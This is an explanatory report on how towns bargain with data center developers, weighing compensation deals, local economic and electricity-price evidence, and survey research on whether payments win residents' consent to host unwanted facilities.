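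Competition between communities can also push the price too low, even without the contests over tax breaks described earlier. A council that ignores the losses to residents of the nearest streets may accept a lower payment than one that counts them.

### Volunteers and the facility siting credo

Volunteer siting asks which towns are interested before anyone selects a site. *How much for this dump* recommends a Dutch auction to find a host without coercion. In the siting version, an agency keeps raising its offer until a town accepts. Mitchell and Carson's 1986 proposal in Resources would have let the town decide by referendum.

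A workshop held in 1989 and 1990, sponsored by MIT and the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, produced a 13-point "facility siting credo" based on the experience of dozens of siting experts. In *Changing perspectives on the facility siting process*, Laws and Susskind (1991) explain the points and insist that they work only together.

Under several of the credo's principles, officials should involve everyone affected, try to build trust, set realistic deadlines and get agreement that doing nothing is unacceptable. That agreement would be hard to get for data centers, since many opponents doubt that the country needs more of them. The credo also calls for a design that suits the problem and for strict safety standards, which a town may not trade away for money.

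The credo sets a higher standard for payment than O'Hare's formula does. Developers should fully compensate the host community for any harm they can't prevent, then add enough to make it better off. Contracts should specify what happens after an accident or a broken promise, including when the facility must shut down.

Under the remaining points, which cover site selection, officials should keep several options open until the end, look for volunteers, consider letting them compete, and avoid putting many unwanted facilities in one place. Laws and Susskind say that a town's expression of interest should be an invitation to negotiate, so that it can ask questions without committing itself. They also say that competition must not push benefits below what is needed to compensate for the harm.

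Maine tried to follow much of this advice when it looked for a place to store low-level radioactive waste. A state authority bought options on at least ten volunteered sites. State law required approval from 60% of voters in the chosen community, so a town could explore an offer and still refuse it.

*Siting Noxious Facilities* (Kunreuther, Fitzgerald and Aarts, 1993) tested the Facility Siting Credo with a questionnaire sent to people involved in 29 successful and unsuccessful attempts to site waste facilities in the United States and Canada. Trust between the developer and the host community was important. Success was most likely when residents thought the facility's design was appropriate and met their community's needs, and seeking volunteer communities looked promising. But people who know that a project succeeded may remember more trust than there was, and an agreement can create trust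 as well as result from it.

### What data center deals contain

Data center developers usually negotiate with one town at a time, and no auction sets the price. The deals differ mainly in whether they offer money or reduce the data center's harm.

The agreement between Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and the data center company QTS is mostly about money. The Gazette reported that QTS will make up to 20 annual payments of $300,000 for each phase of its campus, up to a total of $18 million. Each phase must also create at least 15 well-paid jobs. The payments go into a "community betterment fund". Corridor Business Journal's *Cedar Rapids council approves development agreement for QTS data center project* says the fund will pay for city improvements and nonprofits.

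QTS describes its contribution as "up to $18 million". Each phase provides at most $6 million, so the city gets the full amount only if QTS builds at least three. The original agreement required two. The Gazette reports that an amended plan allows seven phases but keeps the $18 million cap, so any phases after the third would add nothing to the fund. Without the cap, seven phases would bring in up to $42 million. If three phases paid at the same time, the city would receive $900,000 a year for 20 years, which is worth about $11 million today at a 5% annual discount rate.

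Cedar Rapids has about 137,000 residents, so $900,000 a year is less than $7 per person. Divided among the 300 nearest households, it would be $3,000 each. A payment to the city treasury may help the city as a whole but do almost nothing for the people who hear the data center's fans.

This can happen even when the payment is larger than the total harm. Suppose a town of 20,000 households receives $20 million for a project that costs 300 of them $40,000 each, or $12 million in all. If the town divides the money evenly, each household gets $1,000 and the 300 are still $39,000 worse off. The town could instead compensate those 300 in full and have $8 million left for everyone. O'Hare's argument depends on lowering the losses of the people who would otherwise fight the project, so compensating the 300 in full is much more likely to reduce opposition.

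Lancaster, Pennsylvania, bargained directly over the harm its data centers could do. Its 20-year community benefits agreement with Chirisa Technology Parks covers two data centers and includes $20 million for local grants. Half is for economic development and half is for sustainable development and clean energy, according to WHP 580's *Lancaster Council Votes on Data Center Agreement* (2025). The developer also promised to use only clean electricity and to cool the buildings with recycled water. It must pay penalties into a city environmental fund if it uses other energy.

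The noise terms do more for the nearest residents. The City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement* says the centers may not be louder than the existing background noise at nearby homes and parks, with tests before and after they open. Staff may test generators only in the daytime, never on Sundays or federal holidays. The city's *Lancaster CBA Draft* (2025) also lists commitments on air emissions, water, fire safety and electronic waste. In the formula, these promises reduce the chance or cost of a harm, and they reach the people who live closest without anyone having to divide up a fund.

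Other hosts accept payments in lieu of taxes, which are agreed sums that replace property tax. Residents need to know how much tax the payment replaces. A company that pays $1 million a year instead of $3 million in tax receives a $2 million discount each year, even if the town announces the $1 million as a benefit.

Few of these agreements are available for residents elsewhere to study. When the Federation of American Scientists' *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* appeared, Lancaster's was the only fully signed agreement posted publicly.

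### Which promises a town can enforce

Daniel Metzger of Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law told Spotlight PA (2026) that a developer's offer to donate to a school is not always binding. A town can't always fix this by making the payment a contractual condition of approval, because anti-bribery laws make it difficult for officials to explicitly trade approval for benefits. Officials face less legal risk with terms tied to the harm a project may cause, such as limits on water use or payments for emergency services. Such terms fit O'Hare's idea of compensation well, but the anti-bribery laws make an open auction of the town's consent much harder.

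Lancaster's agreement is a contract that the city calls legally enforceable. But enforcing it is up to the city administration, and World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress* warns that local political will may limit how well such agreements work. If a generator keeps a family awake, the city could be unwilling to confront a major taxpayer about it. A contract could avoid this problem by giving nearby residents their own right to sue.

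Vague wording is another weakness. Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* finds that the Lancaster agreement often uses flexible or ambiguous language where it could have set measurable standards. The ban on exceeding background noise is one of the easier terms to check, as long as the city measures background noise properly before the centers open. A court would have much more trouble judging whether a promise to make "reasonable efforts" had been kept.

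Even a clear promise is worth little if the company that made it goes bankrupt or sells the site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development* recommends backing payments with letters of credit, under which a bank pays if the developer doesn't, so the town avoids a costly lawsuit. Laws and Susskind suggest bonds, as well as permits that the operator must renew periodically based on its record. An agreement should also bind any later owner of the site. These protections matter most for promises that fall due years later, such as removing the buildings or guaranteeing house values in 15 years' time.

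National pledges by technology companies are the hardest promises for a town to enforce. In January 2026, Microsoft pledged to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers, and not to ask for local property-tax reductions. Breaking the pledge would embarrass the company, but a town without a contract would probably have no case in court. The town can ask for the same terms in its development agreement, and a state utility commission can write the electricity terms into a large-load tariff, which is designed to make very big customers pay the costs they cause. The town has to ask before it approves the rezoning, while it can still refuse.

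## What host communities gain and lose

A town can bargain well only if it knows how a data center is likely to affect its budget, local electricity bills and the streets nearest the site. Economists published the first careful estimates of several of these effects in 2026. Most of their evidence comes from data centers that opened before 2025, which were usually much smaller than the campuses companies now propose.

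The effects also reach different distances, and the cost of new power plants can fall on people in another state.

| Who is affected | What they can gain | What they can lose | Best estimates so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbors within a mile or two | A higher price for their land | Quiet, views and clean air | Little average change in house prices within 1.5 miles; few public measurements of noise |
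| County or city | Tax revenue and jobs | Tax breaks, water and wear on roads | 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county by one estimate, 3.5% more employment by another |
| The utility's customers | Another customer to share fixed costs | The cost of new plants and lines | Before 2025, anything from a small fall in prices to a rise of about 5% |
| Wider region | Little that depends on the site | Higher wholesale power costs, air pollution, new power lines | $29.4 billion in added costs over four auctions in one regional grid |

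### House prices near the site

Researchers have so far found little sign that data centers lower nearby home prices on average, even though buyers should pay less for a home if a data center makes it less pleasant. *The Effect of Data Center Development on Local Housing Prices and Rents* (Liu, 2026) compared homes in Virginia and Texas within 1.5 miles of a data center with homes 5 to 10 miles away, before and after the center was finished. The average effect on prices was close to zero, although Liu attributes this to differing effects within the sample.

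In Northern Virginia, homes closer to data centers sold for more, according to George Mason University's *Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center* (2025). The data centers may not have raised prices, since developers and home buyers may want the same well-connected land. The City of Linn Valley, Kansas, cites an Indiana study in which homes within about a mile and a half of large data centers gained value about as fast as the surrounding market. The city warns residents that neither Northern Virginia nor the Indiana study area resembles rural Kansas.

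The average change in home values within 1.5 miles of a data center can hide a large loss on the nearest streets. The area within a quarter of a mile is only 1/36 of the area within 1.5 miles. If homes are evenly spread and only those within a quarter of a mile lose value, a 20% loss there lowers the overall average by about 0.6%, which a researcher could easily miss.

### Noise and exhaust

There are few public measurements of how loud data centers are at the nearest homes, but the effects of size and distance can be roughly estimated. Noise from a single fan drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, and doubling the number of identical fans adds about 3 decibels. A campus with 16 times as many fans is therefore about 12 decibels louder at the same distance, and neighbors would have to live four times as far away to hear the same level. A buffer that was wide enough for an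 older, smaller data center may be much too small for a new campus.

Developers can remove much of this noise with slower fans, sound walls and more distance. This is easier before construction, when moving a row of chillers only means changing a drawing. Low-pitched hum is harder to deal with because it passes through walls more easily and counts for less under standard decibel limits.

Exhaust depends even more on a data center's design. Cleaner backup engines and less frequent testing reduce it greatly. Gas turbines that power a campus all day emit much more than backup engines.

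The best-known example is Colossus, the data center in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's AI company xAI. The company brought in gas turbines because the local utility couldn't supply enough power quickly. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group that opposed the turbines, counted 35 of them in aerial photographs. None had an air permit, and xAI relied on an exemption for temporary equipment. The group estimated that the turbines could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog.

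In July 2025 the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines with pollution controls, limiting their combined emissions of nitrogen oxides to 87 tons a year. That is about 6 tons per turbine, at least 80% less than the 34 to 57 tons that opponents had estimated. Neither figure measures the air pollution people breathed. Tests that the city commissioned in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but they left out ozone, the main ingredient of smog.

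A developer could avoid turbine exhaust by waiting for a grid connection, although some of the pollution would then move to power plants elsewhere. Other harms come with any large site. The buildings and power lines take up land, and planting trees to hide the buildings from the road doesn't replace lost farmland. The campus also uses a great deal of power, however well it is designed.

### Jobs, wages and county house prices

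Building a data center takes many workers for a year or two, but running it takes few. In the Harvard Gazette's *Why are communities pushing back against data centers?*, Ben Green, a University of Michigan professor who thinks data centers are a bad deal for their hosts, says the permanent staff is often just 20 to 50 people. *Powerless* (de Villa Bourke, 2026), an undergraduate thesis on Loudoun County, cites an estimate by Virginia's legislative audit commission of about 50 full-time workers for a 250,000-square-foot building. That is about one worker per 5,000 square feet, compared with one per 650 at some distribution centers.

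The American Planning Association's *Data Centers and the Future of Economic Development* suggests that data centers' low staffing may suit places where the working-age population is shrinking, since a factory there might struggle to hire.

Developers often advertise much larger job totals. These usually come from models that start with a project's spending and apply multipliers for jobs at suppliers and at the shops where workers spend their wages. As *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains, such models estimate gross effects, so they don't subtract jobs that people would have had anyway. To estimate the net effect, researchers have to compare places that got data centers with similar places that didn't.

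*Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (Yue and Zeng, 2026) compares counties before and after their first data center opened with similar counties that had none. In the first three years, employment rose by about 0.9% relative to the similar counties. Over the longer term, employment rose by 3.5%, wages by 5% and the number of business establishments by 4.7%.

Almost all of the gain went to metropolitan counties, where employment rose by 4.1% and wages by 5.5%. Less populous counties saw negligible gains in both. Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* attributes the difference to agglomeration, the advantage of having many businesses and workers close together. A city already has electrical contractors, equipment suppliers and engineers that a data center can buy from, and their employees then spend money locally. A rural county has to bring in many of these services from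 outside, so the money spent on them leaves the county. Yue and Zeng did find that unemployment fell slightly in rural counties.

The metropolitan figure of 4.1% is surprisingly large. In a county with 200,000 jobs, it would mean 8,200 more, while the data center itself might employ 100 people. The other jobs would have to come from construction, suppliers, later data centers and local spending, or from growth that would have happened anyway.

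In Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, Dany Bahar and Greg Wright report that counties with data centers were already growing faster than others before the facilities arrived. To correct for this, they compared about 1,500 data centers with 52 projects that companies announced and then canceled. Over a decade, employment rose by 56% in data processing and 43% in telecommunications. Both sectors start small, so this came to only about 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county, and wages didn't change.

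Bahar and Wright's results have changed a lot between versions. An earlier version, *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (2026), covered about half as many facilities and compared host counties with weighted combinations of counties that had no data center. It estimated 4,400 additional private-sector jobs in the median host county and a 3% rise in wages. The newer jobs total appears to cover only data processing and telecommunications, so it doesn't directly replace the 4,400. But the wage gain disappeared, which suggests that the estimates depend heavily on the sample and the comparison group. Canceled projects are a better comparison than ordinary counties, although there are only 52 of them and some may have failed because the local economy or grid was weak.

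In *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) predicted each county's data center growth from its distance to long-distance fiber-optic cables and its share of the country's urban college population in 1980, combined with the industry's growth abroad. Between 1995 and 2020, employment and the number of businesses grew faster in counties with more predicted data center growth. When they compared counties only with others in the same state, the effect on total employment was no longer statistically significant, but the gain in the number of businesses remained.

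These methods also give different results for house prices across a county. Bahar and Wright found a rise of 2% to 5%. Alvarez and colleagues estimated that having a data center added 77 percentage points to house price growth between 1995 and 2020, when the average county's prices rose by 109%. That is far too much to attribute to data centers, because places with early fiber and many graduates probably prospered for other reasons. In a revised version, Alvarez and colleagues replaced their measures with ones that don't predict county outcomes before the industry's expansion, and still found sustained increases in house prices. Lawrence Yun, chief economist of the National Association of Realtors, sees "no single data center effect" across counties. Where prices do rise, homeowners benefit at the expense of renters.

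The rural results matter most for future projects because developers are building farther from cities. Large data centers due to open in 2027 are a median of 34 miles from a major city center, 26% farther than those of 2026, according to Atlanta Agent Magazine's *Is the data center boom affecting residential real estate?* The typical large site in 2026 had 32 homes per square mile around it, down from 116 in 2017. Fewer people will hear the fans at these sites, but Yue and Zeng found almost no gain in jobs in rural areas.

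### Local taxes and state exemptions

For most hosts, taxes are a stronger reason to accept a data center than jobs. Loudoun County, Virginia, has lowered residential property taxes every year for a decade because its more than 70 data centers bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to Minnesota Reformer's *Big Tech wants to build a data center in your city*. Quincy, a Washington farm town with a new school and hospital, has about 30 data centers.

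Loudoun and Quincy are unusual in hosting whole clusters of data centers, so a town with only one should expect less. In Rosemount, Minnesota, where Meta is finishing a large data center, the county assessor expects the project's total tax bill to be $2.6 million in 2028. The city says it could receive up to $20 million over 20 years, which would average $1 million a year, or about 1.5% of the city's 2024 revenue of $68.8 million. The project should also support 148 permanent jobs.

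Some revenue comes from fees. Cheyenne, Wyoming, collected 31% more in building permit fees and 48% more in electricity franchise fees because of data centers, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *How Communities Are Bargaining With Big Tech Over Data Centers*. Permit fees will fall when construction stops. Tax revenue from servers is also less secure than tax revenue from buildings, because servers lose most of their value within a few years and the county depends on the company to keep replacing them.

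States give much of the tax back through incentives. Thirty-eight states offer tax incentives designed for data centers, and legislators in at least 28 of them have introduced bills to change or tighten them. Virginia's sales-tax exemption cost the state an estimated $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to Brookings, or about $180 per resident. Loudoun collects property tax on the same buildings, so Virginians hundreds of miles away in effect help pay for a tax cut there.

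The $1.6 billion overstates the loss if some companies would have built in another state without the exemption. If 70% of the investment would have come anyway, the state gave up about $1.1 billion without gaining any investment in return. Nobody knows the actual percentage, but Bahar and Wright give a reason to think it is high for the biggest companies. In counties with hyperscale data centers, incentives equal only about 2% of construction investment, and companies choose sites mainly for power, land and fiber. Incentives equal 62% of investment in counties with colocation data centers, whose owners rent space to other firms. Tax breaks may well influence where those owners build, but colocation centers also create the fewest jobs.

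### Water and roads

A data center's water use depends mainly on its cooling system. One in downtown Minneapolis uses about 100,000 gallons a day, or about 0.5% of the city water system's spare capacity of at least 20 million gallons a day. Three suburbs on the same system use at least 10 million extra gallons a day in summer. A second Minneapolis developer plans a closed-loop system and says it will use only as much water as two to four homes. These figures leave out the water that power plants use to generate the data centers' electricity.

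In a dry place or a small system, 100,000 gallons might be a serious problem. Alvarez and colleagues found that public water withdrawals rose in counties where the industry grew. Loudoun's water utility has raised its rates because of strain on its recycled-water system, according to de Villa Bourke.

Data center developers can also pay for water system upgrades. The Dalles, Oregon, required them to, and officials said the revenue helped hold a 2025 rate increase to 7% instead of 35%. Issues in Science and Technology reports that residents had trouble checking this because the water quantities in the agreements were redacted as trade secrets.

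A data center affects roads mostly during the year or two of construction, when trucks can damage rural roads. A town can require the developer to repair the damage.

### Electricity bills before 2025

A data center can lower other customers' electricity prices. Much of a utility's cost is fixed, because it has already built power plants and lines that its customers have to pay for. A new customer shares that cost.

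Suppose a utility sells 10 million megawatt-hours a year. It has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and spends $40 per megawatt-hour on fuel and other running costs, so its average price is $140 per megawatt-hour. A data center then asks for another 2 million megawatt-hours a year.

| What happens | New fixed costs per year | Average price per megawatt-hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The utility has spare capacity | $100 million | $132 | −6% |
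| The utility has to build expensive plants and lines | $500 million | $165 | +18% |
| The utility builds them, but the data center never opens | $500 million | $190 | +36% |

If the data center opens, the average price of electricity falls when new fixed costs are under $200 million a year and rises when they are higher. So the effect on bills depends on how much spare capacity the utility has and whether the expected demand arrives.

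Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) found in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* that electricity prices fell over the decade to 2024. Two of the three work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which gets much of its funding from utilities. Developers may choose states where they expect cheap power, so comparing states with many and few data centers could be misleading. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects where data centers go but should not affect electricity prices in any other way.

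They used the length of highway planned for each state in the 1947 federal interstate plan as an instrument for data center capacity, because fiber-optic cables tend to follow highways and data centers tend to follow the cables. After adjusting for population and economic output, they estimated that a 10% increase in a state's data center capacity lowered its average residential price by about 0.4% (95% confidence interval: about 0.1% to 1.2%).

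The size of that fall is uncertain. Using the instrument on 2019 to 2024 alone halved the estimate, and tracking each state over time without the instrument gave an effect close to zero. The 1947 plan is fixed, so it can only be used to compare states with one another, and a state with more planned highway may also have, for example, more cheap land for wind farms, which could itself lower prices. The results are much stronger evidence that data centers didn't raise the average state's residential prices in those years than they are for any particular size of fall.

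A state average can also hide local increases. Yue and Zeng studied counties where a utility's territory was small enough to isolate the effect, and found that prices rose about 5% after a data center opened. This is plausible because one large customer can force a small utility to build a lot. Alvarez and colleagues also found higher prices in counties with more data center growth, but not when they compared counties within the same state. That comparison could miss a real increase, because many utilities charge the same rates across several counties.

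None of these estimates comes close to Green's claim that bills near data centers are rising "often by a factor of two or more."

### Rising costs in the PJM region since then

The strongest evidence that data centers raise bills comes from PJM, which runs the grid and wholesale power market for more than 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM's customers pay for electricity and also for capacity, which is a promise by power plants to be available when demand peaks. PJM buys capacity in auctions.

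*An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), written for New Jersey's utility regulator, reports that PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year that began in June 2024 to $269.92 for the next year, and has been above $300 in every auction since. In July 2026 PJM bought 138,318 megawatts at $325, the highest price the rules allowed, and was still 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement (PJM, 2026). That capacity costs $16.4 billion for the year.

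PJM's independent market monitor attributes $6.3 billion of this, or 38%, to data centers. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) puts their share of the last four auctions at $29.4 billion. Data centers make up only about 12% to 14% of the peak demand PJM expects, but their share of the cost is much larger because every plant in the auction receives the same price, so extra demand raises what customers pay for old plants as well as new ones.

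The monitor estimated that data centers' effect on the capacity market added $11.11 to the cost of each megawatt-hour of wholesale power in the first half of 2026. An average home would pay about $10 more a month if utilities passed this on evenly. But the total wholesale cost rose by $38.34 from a year earlier, to $114.50, and most of the increase came from the price of electricity itself, which was especially high in January. The monitor's figure doesn't include any effect data centers had on that price. In New Jersey, where customers are fully exposed to PJM's prices, average bills rose by 17% to 20% in 2025, only partly because of capacity costs.

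Customers are also paying for data centers that don't exist yet. PJM buys capacity to meet forecast demand, and it attributed nearly 5,100 of the 5,250 megawatts of growth in one year's peak forecast to data centers (PJM, 2025). The monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the costs in the December 2025 auction to data centers, including about $6.2 billion for ones not yet built, according to Utility Dive. In November 2026, state ratepayer advocates and the monitor asked PJM to delay its next auction until it removes data centers from the forecast (Howland, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*, 2026).

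Some analysts put more of the blame on PJM. *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), a newsletter from a firm that sells forecasts of data center power use, estimates that errors in PJM's model will cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Both explanations could be partly right, since a badly designed market can increase what each new data center costs everyone else.

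These costs are compatible with the price falls that Watten and colleagues found, because their data end in 2024, before the high capacity prices took effect. Until then, many utilities had spare capacity or could add it cheaply, as in the first row of the table above. PJM is now closer to the second row. Lahvis and colleagues explain that permits, equipment shortages and uncertainty about future demand have kept developers from building enough new power plants, even at very high prices. Watten and colleagues warn that such limits could reverse their result.

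Their method would also have trouble detecting this kind of cost, because it compares states within a region, and PJM's capacity price rises for customers in many states at once, including states with few data centers. They tested for effects from neighboring states, but their instrument was very weak for that purpose.

A town in PJM therefore can't avoid these capacity costs by refusing a data center that then goes to another part of the region. It would still pay much the same and would lose the tax revenue. A 5% rise in a small utility's own prices, however, does depend on where the data center goes.

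### How large-load tariffs shift the cost

If the data center in the earlier example were on a large-load tariff, it would pay all $500 million in new fixed costs, plus $80 million in running costs. Everyone else would keep paying $140 per megawatt-hour instead of $165.

The tariff also has to cover the risk that the data center closes or uses less power than it asked for. Utilities usually handle this with a minimum bill. If the minimum were 80% of the company's fixed charges and the company used no power, other customers would have to cover the remaining $100 million a year, and the price would rise to $150 rather than $190. But a minimum bill lasts only as long as the contract. If a data center leaves after 15 years and the utility is paying for a power line over 40 years, other customers may have to pay for the last 25.

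Many states have adopted some version of this. Minnesota requires data centers to pay the full cost of their electrical service, including new plants and lines. Virginia's regulator has put large users in a separate rate class with minimum long-term charges, according to the Washington Examiner's *Data centers could help young Americans own a home*. Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have also sought minimum bills or long-term contracts. In Wyoming, Black Hills Energy and Microsoft developed a tariff that allowed the utility to use Microsoft's backup generators when demand was high. This let Black Hills put off building a new power plant.

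A state tariff can assign the cost of a specific substation fairly easily, but it protects customers less well from a rise in regional prices. In the PJM region, a data center could pay every dollar its local utility spends on it and still push up the capacity price for households in another state. The market monitor proposes removing data centers from the main auction and making them buy capacity in their own. Howland's *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (2026) reports that PJM has proposed a separate "backstop" auction to fill the shortfall, but says the plan's success depends on states protecting retail customers from cost shifts.

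### Pollution, power lines and blackouts

A data center on grid power may cause most of its air pollution at power plants far away. Green says the data center boom has often kept fossil fuel plants open after utilities had planned to close them. People who live near those plants have no vote on the data center and receive none of its taxes. A host town can ask a developer to pay for new clean power, but it can't control which plants run.

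New power lines also spread costs beyond the host community. In PJM, transmission costs per megawatt-hour rose 5.6% from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while capacity costs roughly tripled. Transmission costs will probably start to rise faster, because many of the lines for recent projects aren't finished and customers pay for a line over decades.

Large clusters of data centers can also disturb the grid. When the voltage dips, data centers switch to backup systems, which protects the servers but suddenly leaves the grid with too much power. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a fault on one transmission line in Northern Virginia caused more than 3,000 megawatts of data center demand to disconnect, the largest such event on record. Voltage rose across the region, but operators restored normal conditions and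 there was no cascading blackout. Engineers can reduce this risk by designing data centers to stay connected through short dips and to reconnect gradually.

### How much the balance varies between sites

The same building can be a very good deal for one county and a bad one for another. Suppose a data center owes $10 million a year in local taxes and raises electricity prices by 5% for households that pay $150 a month, or $90 a year. If the county uses all of the money to cut household taxes, the average household's yearly gain or loss would be:

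| | County of 10,000 households | County of 100,000 households |
|---|---|---|
| No tax break | +$910 | +$10 |
| 80% tax break | +$110 | −$70 |

A strong large-load tariff that kept bills level would add $90 to every figure and leave the average household ahead in all four cases. The nearest neighbors could still lose. At a 5% interest rate, harm worth $20,000 is equivalent to losing about $1,000 a year. Even in the small county with no tax break, a household harmed that much would end up about $90 a year behind, while the average household gained $910.

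Rural counties have an advantage that the job studies miss, because the same tax payment provides much more per resident where fewer people live. They lose most of this advantage if the state takes the revenue, as West Virginia does, or if the county gives up the revenue to win the project. In a populous county with one data center, the tax gain per household is small enough that whether hosting is worthwhile could depend on electricity prices.

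The most important gap in the evidence is that no study has followed a new gigawatt campus long enough to measure its effects on bills or jobs. Alvarez and colleagues' main estimates stop in 2020, and Bahar and Wright's stop in 2024. Researchers also need house sales and noise readings from within a few hundred yards of a site, where the losses are probably largest.

Some of the other missing figures already exist, but companies keep them private. De Villa Bourke tried to measure the effects of individual hyperscale data centers in Loudoun County but had to give up because the centers' consumption data weren't available. A council can't check a promise about water or predict what a utility will need to build without knowing how much water and power a similar campus uses. States that grant tax exemptions could require companies to publish those figures in return.

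## Whether compensation wins consent

O'Hare's formula implies that an offer of money can only make a neighbor more willing to accept a facility. But in surveys about nuclear waste and power lines, such offers have often had no effect, and some have made people less willing. Towns have still agreed to host landfills and nuclear waste in deals that included payments, usually where they were free to refuse. There is a fair amount of evidence about the payments people say they want for hosting data centers, but very little about what they would accept if a company made a firm offer.

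### Why money halved support in a Swiss survey

In the early 1990s the Swiss nuclear industry was looking for a place to bury low- and medium-level radioactive waste. Frey, Oberholzer-Gee and Eichenberger (1996) studied how residents reacted to offers of compensation in *The Old Lady Visits Your Backyard*. The title alludes to a Swiss play in which a rich woman offers her home town a fortune to kill a man.

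The main evidence is a 1993 survey of 305 people in central Switzerland, which Frey and Oberholzer-Gee also describe in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997). Interviewers first asked whether each person would accept the repository in their own community, and 51% said yes. They then repeated the question, adding that the Swiss parliament had decided to pay every resident of the host community between about $2,200 and $6,500 a year, depending on the version of the question. Only 25% said yes. When the interviewers offered more money to those who refused, just one person switched.

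Frey and colleagues blame the fall on the rejection of bribes and on crowding out, in which people become less willing to act out of public spirit once they are offered payment. Someone might accept the waste because it has to go somewhere and their community is the safest place. If the government then offers $5,000, the decision starts to look like a sale, and $5,000 may seem too little for living near radioactive waste. Someone else might refuse because they think it is wrong to sell a vote, and a larger offer may only make them angrier. Frey (1997) writes in *From the Price to the Crowding Effect* that crowding out is the only effect that systematically works against the usual effect of a higher price.

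A generous offer could also make people think the site is more dangerous than they had assumed. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked respondents about this, and only 6% saw high compensation as a sign of high risk.

The size of the drop is less certain than it looks, because the same people answered both questions. Someone who has just agreed to take the waste without payment may find it odd to be offered money a minute later and wonder what they missed. No separate group heard only the offer with payment, which is how people would usually hear a real one.

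After the survey, the developer chose the village of Wolfenschiessen and offered it compensation, and in 1994 a town meeting there voted to accept the repository. Voters in the surrounding canton then rejected it in 1995 and again in 2002. Frey and colleagues suggest that a developer can eventually win a host's support through what they call a "compensation cycle". The survey therefore seems to have measured people's first reaction to the idea of payment better than it predicted their vote on a negotiated deal.

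Nagra, the organization responsible for Swiss nuclear waste, has since proposed a repository at a different site, Nördlich Lägern. In autumn 2023 it commissioned a survey of 1,006 people across the country and 800 in that region, according to its *What does Switzerland think about the deep geological repository?* gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance* reports that a majority accepted the proposal. Eighty-four percent of respondents thought it fair to store Swiss waste in Switzerland, and 86% wanted the problem solved as soon as possible. Payment could crowd out this kind of public spirit. People may feel much less duty to host a data center, since a technology company could put it almost anywhere.

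### Later tests in Nevada and Germany

In *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*, Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990) surveyed 1,001 Nevadans and 1,201 people nationwide about the planned repository at Yucca Mountain. Offering yearly payments did not significantly reduce opposition to a local repository. Nevadans' answers depended more on whether they thought the waste would endanger future generations and whether they trusted the Department of Energy to manage it safely.

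Congress had picked Nevada in 1987 over the state's objections, so the offer was compensation for something the government already meant to do. Slovic, Flynn and Layman, in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste*, describe the results of more than a dozen surveys over five years on high-level radioactive waste as "uniformly negative". Compensation might have worked better in a state that had volunteered, or with an agency that people trusted.

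A large German experiment avoided the main flaw in the Swiss survey by making different offers to different people. Simora (2017), in *The Effect of Financial Compensation on the Acceptance of Power Lines*, asked people to vote in an imaginary referendum on new overhead lines in their immediate neighborhood. Everyone first read that Germany's shift to renewable energy depended on a larger grid and that expert planners had recommended the route. Some then heard of a yearly payment to their community, which the law would require it to spend on nature conservation and the landscape. Others heard that each household would receive the money directly, and a control group heard of no payment.

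Of the 2,151 people in the control group, 66.8% voted for the line. The votes in the other groups, each with about 700 to 780 people, were:

| Yearly payment per household | Paid to the community | Paid to each household |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 64.7% in favor | 62.0% in favor |
| €250 | 64.6% in favor | 61.4% in favor |
| €500 | 67.7% in favor | 64.4% in favor |

None of the community payments made a statistically significant difference. Paying households €100 or €250 reduced support by about 5 percentage points, a much smaller drop than the 26 points in Switzerland but unlikely to be due to chance. The €500 payment had no significant effect. Simora takes this as a hint that larger sums might eventually help, although the differences between the three household groups could be due to chance.

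He can't say whether the household payments crowded out public spirit or made people suspect that the line would harm them. He also warns that people tend to ask for more in surveys than they would actually accept, so the payments might win more support in a real referendum. Even the largest offer, €500 a year for 20 years, is worth about €6,200 today at a 5% discount rate, which is modest compensation for a homeowner who expected a pylon to lower the price of the house by €20,000. Homeowners were about 10 percentage points less likely than other people to vote for the line.

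Other experiments are more favorable to payment. Simora summarizes a 2016 study of power lines across the European Union, in which Cohen and colleagues found that paying communities slightly raised acceptance in most countries. Germany was an exception, but each version of the question had fewer than 100 German respondents. *Nuclear waste in my backyard* (Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized choice experiment in which people were less willing to accept nuclear power if it meant a waste repository nearby. Economic incentives reduced this effect. This doesn't contradict the Swiss result outright, because the experiment measured support for nuclear power, while the Swiss interviewers asked only about the repository.

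The Swiss and German results probably exaggerate the danger of offering money for data centers, because crowding out can only remove support that already exists. Suppose an offer drives away half of a project's existing supporters. In the Swiss survey, 51% were willing to accept the repository without payment, so 52% of the others would have had to change their minds to keep total support the same. If only 18% of people support a local data center before the offer, 11% of the others would have to change their minds.

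### Why the Massachusetts siting law failed

According to Wheeler, a 1980 Massachusetts law required developers of hazardous waste plants to negotiate with host communities, but developers tried to use it in seven towns and failed in all of them.

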